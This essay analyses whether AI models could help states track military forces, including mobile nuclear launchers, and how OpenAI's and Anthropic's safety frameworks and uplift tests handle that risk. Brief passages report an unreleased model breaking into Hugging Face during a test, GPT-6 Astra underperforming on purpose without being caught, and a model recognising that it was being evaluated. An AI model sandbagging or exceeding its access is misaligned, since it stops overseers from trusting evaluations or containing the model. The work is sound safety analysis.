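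The Inquirer reported the same week that US officials and intelligence experts disagreed about whether the Chinese firms' public tools posed a real threat and whether America's adversaries were using them.

The State Department's fact sheet *Disrupting Iran’s Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (8 May 2026) announced sanctions on three Chinese companies. The department sanctioned MizarVision under a provision on helping Iran with arms, but the only conduct it described was publishing open-source images of US military activity. It accused The Earth Eye of providing satellite imagery to Iran, and Chang Guang Satellite Technology of collecting images of US and allied sites in response to Iranian requests.

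The strongest public claim linking images to deaths concerns a later attack, on 17 July, when Iranian ballistic missiles killed three American troops at an air base in Jordan. *U.S. Links Chinese Satellite Imagery to Iranian Strike That Killed Three Troops* (Bergengruen, Holliday and Seth, 2026) reported that Iran had bought high-resolution images of the base from Chinese entities before the attack, and more afterwards. Its sources, US officials, said they had connected the images to the strike, but they would not name the suppliers and did not accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement. China rejected the claim and demanded proof. No public evidence ties MizarVision or its labelling software to the images.

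Iran had other ways to see the bases. i24NEWS's *Chinese spy satellite guided Iran's strikes on US bases across Middle East* summarizes a Financial Times investigation from April, which found that the Revolutionary Guards had secretly acquired a Chinese-built satellite already in orbit. In December, Political Wire's *Nvidia Chips Trained Satellite Targeting U.S. Bases* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that export-controlled American chips had helped train AI to spot military targets in images from a satellite sold to the Guards, apparently the same one. The Washington Post had earlier reported that Russia was giving Iran targeting information. According to The Jerusalem Post, the US government sanctioned the Iranian firm DadeNegar in August, accusing it of using commercial Chinese imagery to help Iran's military target US forces.

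If the CNBC report is accurate, Iran was using specialised image analysis on its own supply of pictures. MizarVision's posts might then have added little or been a useful second opinion, and the published evidence doesn't show which.

### Matches between images and strikes

Iran attacked several places shown in MizarVision's pictures, including al-Udeid and the site of an American missile-defence battery in Jordan. FlightGlobal reported the overlap but said it was unclear whether Iran had used the pictures.

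The overlap is weak evidence because Iran had good reason to attack those places anyway. Al-Udeid, for example, is the largest US base in the Middle East, and its location is publicly known. Suppose Iran attacked eight of ten bases that MizarVision had shown. If it also attacked eight of every ten similar bases that the company had not shown, publication would have made no visible difference. Nobody has published that comparison, and it would be hard to make because the company chose to show the bases that mattered most.

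Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, infers from a change in Iran's attacks that it had outside satellite imagery and analysis. By March, Iran was launching fewer missiles but choosing targets more selectively, with a focus on radars, refuelling aircraft and communications. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a country running short of missiles would also choose its targets more carefully without any new information, and Iran's own satellite or Russian help would produce the same pattern.

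ABC's follow-up included a warning that Iran might be able to target sites as small as 0.3 square metres. That figure seems to refer to the detail visible in the images. Such detail is worrying for a parked aircraft or a radar, but if a target moves, a sharper image only shows more precisely where it was when the image was taken.

### Withholding the pictures

Planet normally releases its high-resolution images within hours. In early March it imposed a 96-hour delay on those of the Middle East, and on 10 March it extended the delay to 14 days (eNCA, *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*). The company wanted to prevent adversaries from using its images to attack the United States and its allies (eNCA; Arab News, *Satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*, 2026). In April it stopped releasing any affected images taken on or after 9 March. The US government had asked all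 imagery providers to withhold such images voluntarily, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026).

The effect of a delay depends almost entirely on whether the target moves. A carrier at 30 knots could travel more than 5,000 kilometres in 96 hours, so a four-day delay would be more than enough to protect it. A runway will still be in the same place after 14 days. Extending the delay from four days to 14 most helps protect targets that move occasionally, such as an air-defence battery that stays in one position for a week before moving.

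A delay also withholds fresh data, which no amount of AI labour can replace. If a government worried about AI-assisted tracking could control fresh imagery, doing so might therefore protect it more than controlling models would.

The US government probably can't control enough of the supply of satellite imagery. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) summarizes a New York Times opinion piece by the open-source analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs. They quote Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, who said that when American companies stopped selling images, competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered images of the same places. The attack in Jordan supports his claim. It came more than four months after Planet first delayed its images, and US officials say Iran bought its images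 from Chinese suppliers.

People without another supplier lost access. The restrictions extended to Gaza and southern Lebanon, where humanitarian groups and journalists had relied on the images. Earlier in the war, such images had helped reporters show that damage to American bases was greater than the US government had admitted. Planet had restored some access by November.

### Claude and the US Navy

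Anthropic has reported the clearest public example of someone using a general model to look for real military forces. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an actor with links to Iran who used Claude to collect and analyse public information about US naval forces in the region. With Claude's help, the actor automated part of the work, compiled the results into handbooks and drew up targeting recommendations. Anthropic banned the account and shared its findings with government authorities.

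The targets were moving ships. Claude helped combine scattered information and write the software that processed it, which goes well beyond labelling pictures. Anthropic thinks the need for this kind of labour has been protecting military forces, and in this case someone was trying to use Claude to reduce it.

The published account describes only the attempt. It gives no information on whether the positions were accurate or how old they were when they reached the handbook, and it does not link the work to any attack. The user's requests to Claude would look much the same whether the actor ended up with an accurate, timely picture of the fleet or a long document of outdated information.

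The same account worked on software for Iranian state systems, including part of a domestic surveillance platform, which makes a connection to the government more plausible. Anthropic says all but one unrelated misuse case in its report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The Iranian actor therefore did not have Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which did best in Anthropic's tests of locating photos. A more capable model might have helped more, but the public information available to it would still have been old.

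Another case in the report shows how a general model can help plan attacks without locating targets. A researcher in China used Claude to build software that ranks radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability, for planning how to suppress an opponent's air defences. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic found indications of a link to China's Academy of Military Sciences. The software started with a list of targets, so it may have saved time in deciding what to strike, but it would be no use against a launcher whose position was not on the list.

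### What a provider's cases leave out

Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, which it acknowledges "aren't typical misuse". The report might look the same if Claude had greatly helped ten such actors and wasted the time of another hundred. It also has no comparison group, so readers can't tell what the Iranian actor would have achieved with a search engine and a few more weeks.

The cases may also understate the problem, because Anthropic sees only the activity it detects on its own service. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence work, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that some actors had moved to open-source models when the company's safeguards became too much trouble. He was talking about actors in general, and the article deals with surveillance of people, but anyone tracking ships could do the same. The Chinese researcher with the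 air-defence software was already running another model on an internal network alongside Claude.

Klein told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. In one example, a Chinese religious affairs office replaced many teams of analysts with a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. Of these cases, this is the best real-world evidence that general models can clear a backlog, but the number of investigations does not show how many were correct. Accuracy matters more in strategic target-tracking, because a state that strikes the wrong truck may receive a nuclear missile in return, while an office that harasses the wrong person can carry on as before.

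Despite these gaps, provider reports are still useful because a company can see a user's attempt while it is going on. Governments and journalists normally discover a weapons programme from recovered equipment or public sources, often after someone has used the weapon.

### A Chinese agent for satellite images

Militaries are also building systems of this kind openly. Chinese aerospace researchers presented the Air Target Agent System in April 2026, and Kong (2026) described it the following month in *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting*. The system combines language models with software agents that break a task into parts, choose an algorithm for each and recover from failures without human intervention.

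With this design, the language model doesn't have to mark exactly where an object is in a satellite image, a task on which general models showed weakness in tests. It can pass the image to a specialised detector and decide what to do with the result. A test of the language model alone could therefore underestimate the whole system.

The system's developers say it reduces analysis time. One of them, Wang Lei of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, described its use in larger, real applications as something to explore in future. The system is evidence of what Chinese researchers want to build and think they can build, but not yet evidence that anyone has found a moving target with it.

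Kong also mentions reports that the United States is using large AI models at every stage of targeting in the Iran war, from analysing satellite images to selecting what to strike. This may be the most important real case, since the country with the best sensors is combining them with general models. But how those systems work is classified, so outsiders can learn almost nothing about their accuracy.

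### How near these cases come to a survivable nuclear force

None of the cases amounts to tracking a survivable nuclear force. The ones that come closest each lack something different.

| Case | Nuclear force? | Moving? | What the searchers learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese silo fields | Yes | No | Where the silos are, but not which hold missiles |
| French submarine crews | Yes | Yes | Approximate patrol dates, but no positions at sea |
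| MizarVision's carrier images | No | Yes | Positions of large ships on the surface |
| Claude and the US Navy | No | Yes | Unknown |

Neither of the two nuclear cases involved a general model. The two cases with moving ships involved conventional forces, which try much less hard to hide than missile submarines do. A carrier has to launch aircraft and meet supply ships, while a missile submarine on patrol has almost nothing to do except avoid being noticed.

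The most relevant claim for land-based forces is on MizarVision's website, where the company says it can follow the whole transport of American medium-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific region "in real time". These are presumably the US Army's new Typhon missiles, which fire from launchers on trailers. The claim is more likely to describe the launchers' journey by air or sea to a well-publicised deployment than the tracking of launchers that have left their base and hidden, which would be alarming. A person familiar with the company's platform told the Inquirer that it has no real-time access to American imaging sources, which also makes the claim hard to take literally.

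Tracking a mobile launcher with commercial satellites alone would be hard. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* reports that Vantor can photograph a high-priority place 15 times a day and deliver a picture in as little as 15 minutes. If the pictures were evenly spaced, they would be taken 96 minutes apart, so even with the fastest delivery the latest one would be 111 minutes old just before the next arrived. By then, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be up to 74 kilometres away, which leaves an area of about 17,000 square kilometres to search. Someone would also need to know in advance which place to photograph.

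Governments have better satellites than that, and commercial coverage is improving. Scientific American also cites Igor Morić of Princeton University, who calculates that all the commercial imaging satellites together could photograph every place on Earth every few hours. A truck could still travel a long way between photographs.

Militaries have also used public tracking to mislead the people doing it. When the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025, it knew that hobbyists were following its B-2 bombers on public flight-tracking sites. According to FlightGlobal, the Pentagon sent a group of B-2s west over the Pacific for the hobbyists to see, while the strike force flew east. The B-2 can carry nuclear weapons, but it carried conventional bombs on this mission.

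## What developers and governments test for now

A developer's safety framework largely determines whether it tests a model for tracking abilities before release. These frameworks are published rules on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's is worth examining closely because the company has published the criteria a danger must meet to be included.

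### The dangers on OpenAI's list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides dangerous capabilities into two groups. The three "Tracked Categories" are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI fixes thresholds for them in advance and measures these capabilities before each major release. The five "Research Categories" are dangers that OpenAI can't yet measure rigorously, or that matter mainly because they could weaken its other safeguards. One covers nuclear and radiological threats, and the others cover models that act alone for long periods, copy themselves, hide their abilities or undermine safeguards.

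Finding another state's military forces is in neither group, though two entries come close. The nuclear category covers help with developing or gaining access to a nuclear weapon undetected, but not help with finding a rival's weapons. The cybersecurity category includes hacking into military systems, so OpenAI's cybersecurity tests would be relevant if a state used a model to break into a rival's network and steal the positions of its launchers, but not if it used the model to work out the same positions from satellite images.

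OpenAI reviews the tracked categories periodically, or when it learns something significant, and may consult academics, industry bodies and the US government. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee provides oversight. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological threats from the tracked group to the research group.

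OpenAI's reasons for moving the nuclear category also bear on tracking. The company argued that building a nuclear weapon takes scarce materials and specialized equipment, and that nobody can fully study the subject without classified information. It didn't suggest that the harm would be small. OpenAI would face the same problem of access to classified information if it tried to test whether a model could find missile launchers.

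In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework further. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) calls this a rewrite. Two events led to it: an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, and another model, Astra, appeared close to the highest cybersecurity threshold. The announced changes concern monitoring, alignment and computer security, and OpenAI mentioned no new category of danger.

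The Hugging Face breach is also a warning about relying on a list of tracked categories. Constantin writes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it underestimated what the model could do. Cybersecurity had been a tracked category for more than a year by then. OpenAI would be even more likely to underestimate an ability it doesn't test for.

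By November, OpenAI still tracked the same three categories, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses the two new models, Astra and Sol, in each. According to the results quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models reached the higher threshold, "Critical", for cybersecurity and the lower one, "High", for biology and chemistry. Only Astra reached High for self-improvement.

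### Wording that could cover tracking without naming it

OpenAI wrote a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It lists four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model.

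The legal document sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the older Preparedness Framework. It covers any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A missile that killed 60 soldiers in a barracks would meet only the legal document's threshold.

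OpenAI's definition of nuclear risk, read broadly, might include strategic target-tracking. It covers enabling nuclear attacks, including by greatly increasing the impact malicious actors could achieve in the "use" of such weapons. A state that could find its rival's launchers could certainly do more with the warheads it already has.

However, OpenAI's scale for measuring this risk would not register the ability, even in a model that could locate every mobile launcher in China. A model reaches the second of three tiers when it can help novices create known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the third when it can help an expert develop a dangerous new one, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

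The treatment of public information also fits tracking poorly. OpenAI gives "aggregates publicly available information" as an example of the lowest tier. This suits biological weapons, because anyone can collect the published papers but the laboratory work remains hard. In tracking, collecting and connecting the information may be most of the work. A scale designed for weapon-making could therefore rate a model as harmless even when its ability to collect and connect public information makes it useful to a military analyst.

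Developers may not test for a risk even when the law names it. Harmful manipulation is on the legal list, but OpenAI thinks monitoring users after release may deal with much of it better than testing models beforehand. The same could be true of some target-tracking, since Anthropic caught the Iran-linked user by monitoring its own service. But no developer can monitor a state that runs a downloaded model on its own computers, so those models have to be tested before release to learn what they can do before a state has them.

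| Document | Dangers it covers | Tracking of military forces |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement, and five research categories | Not named, though hacking military systems counts as a cybersecurity risk |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of control | Not named, but a broad reading of "nuclear" might include it |
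| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card | The three tracked categories | Not one of the tracked capabilities |
| Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, unintended behaviour | Not tested |
| Anthropic's September 2026 tests | Locating people and photos, writing drone software | Space and undersea warfare named as future work |

These documents come from two companies, and other developers may draw their lines elsewhere.

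Outside testers contribute to some of the cards. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released in September, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluated the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and how easily people can monitor it. Both are very important for a model that might break into other people's computers. But neither would reveal whether the model could find missile launchers, because a perfectly obedient model with that ability would use it for whoever was giving the orders.

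### Whether tracking meets OpenAI's criteria

A danger has to meet all five of OpenAI's criteria to become a tracked category. It must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Applying the published wording to tracking gives different results for conventional and nuclear forces:

| Criterion | Tracking conventional forces | Strategic target-tracking |
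|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Met | Met |
| Measurable | Partly met | Failed for now |
| Severe | Usually failed | Met |
| Net new | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Met | Met for a strike, failed for an arms race |

OpenAI must identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to severe harm before it calls a danger plausible, but it doesn't have to show that the harm is likely. Such a pathway exists for mobile launchers. A model could clear a backlog of images and reports, a state could learn from them where its rival's launchers have gone, and its leaders could decide in a crisis to strike first. The pathway for submarines is weaker because it needs either a large gain from sonar data or a new way to detect submarines.

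A state's fear of being found could also plausibly lead to harm, but it fits the criterion awkwardly. The criterion requires frontier AI to enable the harm, and a mistaken belief about AI could cause the harm even if the model were useless. OpenAI would have to decide whether such cases count.

Measurability is the most serious obstacle. OpenAI wants evaluations that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". The published tests, which use holiday photos, social-media posts and pictures of fixed military sites, fall far short of that standard for nuclear forces.

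OpenAI's biology tests also rely on stand-ins, as a defender of testing could point out, since nobody asks a model to help release a real pathogen. But OpenAI can check whether those stand-ins are meaningful. It runs inexpensive automated tests first, then can order what it calls a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a review by independent experts. A similar check for tracking would compare a model's answers with the true positions of hidden launchers. Their owner won't reveal those positions, and a rival that knows some of them will keep its knowledge classified. A company working alone therefore can't meet the criterion, although a government with the right data might.

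Severity is easy to establish. One warhead on a large city could kill many more than the thousands of people that the framework requires. The criterion concerns the size of the harm if it happens, so even a very small probability is enough. Suppose that general models raised the chance of a nuclear war in a given year from 1% to 1.001%, and that such a war would kill 100 million people. The expected cost would be

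0.00001 × 100,000,000 = 1,000 deaths a year

No evaluation could detect a change that small, but it would be worth a lot of effort to prevent.

Tracking conventional forces usually doesn't enable enough harm to meet the severity threshold in either of OpenAI's frameworks. The missile attack on the base in Jordan killed three American troops, which is far below both thresholds. Sinking an aircraft carrier with thousands of people aboard would be an exception. Outsiders can therefore test the kind of tracking that mostly falls below OpenAI's thresholds much better than the kind that meets them.

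A danger is "net new" if existing tools, without frontier AI, could not produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those actors. Whether target-tracking qualifies depends on which outcome OpenAI means. A successful disarming strike would almost certainly be new, since no state is known to be able to carry one out, but a faster search of satellite images would not, since the University of Missouri's detector already provided one in 2017.

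The criterion is easier to meet because it mentions actors and costs. A small nuclear-armed state might have some satellite images but too few analysts to examine them. If a general model gave it the analytical capacity of a much larger country, that capacity would be new to the state, even if the United States had had it for decades.

OpenAI suggests using the tools available in 2021 as a baseline, which could overstate the model's contribution. Suppose a search would take analysts 60 hours with 2021 tools, six hours with the best specialised software of 2026, and five hours with a general model. The model would be 12 times faster than the 2021 tools but only 1.2 times faster than the specialised software a well-equipped military could use instead.

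A fixed baseline is useful when testing for biological weapons uplift because, without one, each new model could look harmless if it was only slightly better than the last, even as the total help available to a terrorist kept growing. Militaries, unlike terrorists, also keep buying better specialised tools, so a tester of tracking uplift would need to know how much the model improves on both a fixed baseline and the tools militaries currently have.

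The last criterion requires that people feel the harm immediately or have no feasible way to remedy it. A nuclear strike meets both conditions. An arms race meets neither, because it develops over years and governments can negotiate an end to it. A decision to keep missiles ready to launch on warning also fails the criterion, because a later government could reverse it. The slower harms are probably more likely, so the criterion excludes much of what worries strategists.

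One argument for leaving this subject entirely to governments is that nuclear stability depends partly on treaties, alliances and military doctrine, which no AI company controls. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it removed persuasion from its framework, arguing that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. But persuasion mostly does harm through many small effects, whereas a model might supply the one missing ability that makes a particular strike feasible. Governments would need to know about that ability before they could do much about it, and the developer might be the first to find out.

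Under its own rules, then, OpenAI has good reason to make strategic target-tracking a research category, but no reason to make it a tracked category today. Research categories exist partly for dangers that need more study before anyone can measure them properly.

### What adding it to the list would change

For a research category, OpenAI commits to further work on how harm could occur, better measurements, and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. It does not commit to setting a threshold or to testing before every release. Its promise to publish results for major releases covers only the tracked categories, so outsiders might learn very little about a research category.

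The smallest change would be to extend the existing nuclear category, which covers acquiring nuclear weapons, to include finding those of other states. The planned response for that category is to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government, with allowance for classified information. Consultation suits tracking because the government has the data, but it is also awkward because the government is among the few organisations that could use the ability and might prefer that the model keep it.

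A tracked category has much larger consequences. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It then required monitoring whenever anyone at the company ran Astra with tools. In its August announcement, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored. The company also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold.

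OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the threshold. The company released the model two days later with stronger safeguards, less than four weeks after the first warning. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model only until it has specified adequate protections. A threshold for tracking might make a company spend a lot of money and change its practices, but it would not necessarily keep the model off the market.

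The safeguards would probably also work less well for tracking. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask for a working attack on a hospital's computers, but journalists, aid workers and people who verify arms agreements have good reasons to ask what a satellite image shows. Their questions may look just like those of somebody choosing targets. Blocking every such question would make these models much less useful for reassurance.

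Some of OpenAI's evaluation rules would work well for target-tracking tests. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available. For tracking, that should mean letting the model use a specialised image detector, as China's Air Target Agent System does, instead of testing how well the model reads images on its own. When OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, it also gives further training as an example of what testers should try. Köksal and Alatan's experiment with air-defence sites suggests that further training could matter more than any other choice testers make.

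Low scores also need more scrutiny than they used to. In adversarial tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without being caught. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing that it was being evaluated. No evidence suggests that a model has hidden an ability to find military forces, but testers who got a poor result would have to consider the possibility. OpenAI's framework allows for this by assuming a cautious upper estimate of the model's abilities.

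### When the likely user is a trusted government

OpenAI's safeguards deal mainly with malicious users and with models that cause harm on their own. Strategic target-tracking involves neither if the user is the US government or an ally acting within the law.

One safeguard OpenAI describes is giving a capability only to people who will not use it to cause the harm in question. This works for biology because a trusted laboratory does not want to start an epidemic. A trusted military, however, would want the tracking ability in order to track its rivals, which might frighten them into preparing to launch on warning. OpenAI could therefore test a model thoroughly, restrict it to approved governments and follow its own rules, and still make a nuclear crisis more dangerous.

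US officials could reasonably argue for damage limitation and add that China won't ask its own developers to hold back. A safety framework cannot settle that dispute, but one that leaves out the strongest military customers would miss much of the danger in this case, because they have the sensors and warheads that could make a model's help matter.

Competition between developers adds to the problem. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other company. In Anthropic's tests, downloadable Chinese models located people from their posts almost as accurately as the leading closed models. If they were also nearly as good at tracking strategic targets, developers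 could invoke such an exception almost as soon as they had set a threshold.

### Anthropic's plan for early-warning tests

Anthropic has tested military abilities that have no category in OpenAI's published list. Its September 2026 account of those tests contains the most direct statement from a developer about strategic target-tracking. Anthropic warns of "geopolitical disruption" on the grounds that better algorithms for sensing and responding to the environment would be valuable in space and undersea warfare as well as in drones. It calls listing the possibilities and developing tests to provide early warning "a crucial area of work for us".

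Anthropic's statement is mainly about help with research, and better processing of sonar data would be a clear example. Space warfare is a broader term that could include using satellites to find mobile launchers, but also attacking satellites, which would threaten a state's ability to detect an attack more than it would threaten its missiles. Anthropic does not mention nuclear forces in the statement, so the tests might not cover them.

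It also doesn't give a date, a threshold or an action that a bad result would trigger. Anthropic says only that such abilities may affect how developers should train, safeguard and release models, or how people might use them "to preserve stability and liberty". An outsider couldn't show that the company had broken this commitment, whereas people can hold OpenAI to the thresholds it publishes for its tracked categories.

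The looser approach has the advantage that a research team can start measuring an ability before anyone has shown that it meets five criteria. Strategic target-tracking can't meet the second criterion unless someone does that work. Anthropic has already acted on a related danger without waiting for a formal category. After finding that people were misusing Claude to develop weapons, it introduced software to detect and block such requests.

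In the same account, Anthropic also argues for protecting democracies' advantage in computing power and warns about secret models in the hands of China's military. An early-warning test built around that concern might be designed to detect signs that a rival was catching up. The same result on an American model could worry Beijing just as much, and a developer that wanted to reduce the risk of nuclear war would have to treat either result as a warning.

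Waiting for misuse to appear, as happened with drones, would be a poor way to learn about submarine detection. Drone makers and surveillance offices left records on Anthropic's service, but a navy that had found a way to track missile submarines would have done the work on its own computers and would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

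## Setting a threshold for destabilizing uplift

Anthropic wants tests that would warn of dangerous advances in space and undersea warfare, but it has not said what result would count as a warning. If nobody sets that threshold before testing begins, a developer with a launch date to meet will find it easy to decide that a worrying result is acceptable.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes two kinds of threshold. A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do. A risk threshold sets how much extra harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. For example, a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a few percentage points. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle, but that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. They recommend using a risk threshold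 to help set the capability threshold, then relying mainly on the capability threshold.

### Why thresholds for other dangers fit poorly

A higher score on a target-tracking evaluation does not always mean a higher risk. The more a model helps a terrorist make a weapon, the greater the danger, but the danger of helping a government find a rival's missiles depends on what both governments then decide. The same improvement might tempt one state to strike and help another verify compliance with an arms agreement.

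There are also no past attempts to learn from, because no state has ever tried to destroy a nuclear-armed rival's whole arsenal. By contrast, aviation engineers have decades of flights and faults to work from. US aviation rules cited by Koessler and colleagues say that failures that would prevent a safe flight should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) bases one of its thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on how often real plots had succeeded.

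Most thresholds for weapons misuse assume an inexperienced user. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, recruited people with little relevant education and excluded experts. Assuming inexperience makes sense for terrorism, but the most likely users of strategic target-tracking are intelligence services with classified tools. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that companies often don't specify whether their thresholds concern a novice or an expert, and that evaluations may underestimate the risk as a result.

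Beliefs about capability also matter more for target-tracking than for terrorism, because a government that overestimates its rival's tracking may put its own missiles on alert, while a terrorist who overestimates a chatbot will probably fail.

### What uplift trials in biology have found

Biology has the most developed methods for measuring uplift. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. The assessors did not know who had used a model.

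Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. People with models did get further through most of the intermediate steps, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So even a trial of this size could not establish whether the models lowered people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

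The models had done much better on written biology tests than their users did in the laboratory. Participants struggled to get accurate answers on some tasks, and the work required manual skills that are hard to learn from text. Tracking depends less on manual skill, but a lack of recent images could cause a similar gap between test scores and real use.

Between the second and eighth weeks, people without a model became more convinced that one would have helped them, while people who had one came to think it was helping less. This is only suggestive because most of them were undergraduates, but a government guessing at a rival's secret system could easily overestimate its usefulness in the same way.

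Gupta and colleagues applied a fixed uplift threshold in a study of 527 people, who wrote plans for hypothetical attacks, some with a model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones a model had helped with. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons, equaled at least 10% of the scoring range, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one.

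Only the radiological plans met this standard. In each of the four fields, however, experts judged between 19% and 69% of the model's instructions to be as good as an expert's. The model therefore exceeded the threshold for expert-level instruction in four fields and the threshold for material uplift in one. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when testers tried again.

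*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) objects to this kind of pass-or-fail test and argues that uplift studies should describe how a model changes people's work instead of looking for one statistical answer. That approach would suit tracking in one respect, because it matters a great deal whether analysts check the model's answers or just pass them on. But a developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and a description alone doesn't establish how much uplift should rule out release.

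### What testers could measure

The cheapest measure is a score on proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that testers first show that a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks, and suggests that the proxy should explain at least a quarter of the variation in new data. The published photo and satellite tests have not passed any such check for missile launchers.

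Testers could instead measure the time or labour a model saves analysts who already have good tools. Anthropic's report on misuse uses "uplift" broadly, for how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and looks at "speed, scale, and depth". Its hacking cases illustrate speed and scale. One breach went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, and one criminal searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys left in their code. The report doesn't define depth precisely, but in tracking it could mean how much a state learns about each target, such as whether it is a launcher or a decoy.

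Faster analysis has diminishing returns for tracking. If a launcher can drive at 40 kilometres an hour, a missile needs 30 minutes to reach it, and analysis takes an hour, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 11,300 square kilometres when the missile lands. Cutting the analysis to five minutes shrinks the area to about 1,700 square kilometres. Cutting it again to one minute leaves about 1,300, because the missile's flight now takes up nearly all the time. A model five times faster than its predecessor could therefore be hardly any more dangerous.

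Scale probably matters more, since an attacker has to watch every launcher at once. A test that timed analysts on one target would not measure scale.

Comparing a general model with specialised systems comes closer to measuring real uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. For tracking, the people would need to be skilled analysts with a good image detector. *Beyond Automation* (2026) offers a design from computer security that pairs professional testers by experience and randomly chooses which member of each pair may use a model. Skilled analysts are much scarcer than undergraduates, though, so a tracking study would probably be small and its results imprecise.

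Experts could also judge directly how a model affects the survivability of nuclear forces. They can consider submarines, decoys and communications together, which no single test does. But experts disagree, as they did at the RAND workshops on AI and nuclear war. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says a risk threshold should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same conclusion. Asking experts whether a model is "destabilizing" would not meet that standard. If they instead estimated how many of 100 launchers would survive with and without the model, their answers would at least show where they disagree.

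Experts may also defer to the first estimate they see. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one test for this, in which a cybersecurity expert reviewed 12 probabilities after researchers had falsified three of them, along with the reasons given for those three. A reviewer who accepts the false figures probably isn't adding much judgement of their own.

### How many launchers would escape

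Suppose that a hypothetical country has 100 mobile launchers, and that an attacker locates each one independently with the same probability and destroys every launcher it locates. The expected number that escape is then easy to calculate.

| Chance of locating each launcher | Average number that escape | Chance that none escapes | Chance that no more than two escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | About 1 in 38,000 | 0.2% |
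| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 92% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% | Over 99.9% |

With 100 launchers, the chance that none escapes is the chance of locating any one of them, raised to the 100th power. To be 90% sure of getting them all, an attacker needs about a 0.999 probability of locating each one. An attacker who could accept up to two escapes, as some supporters of damage limitation might, would need only about 0.99 for the same confidence.

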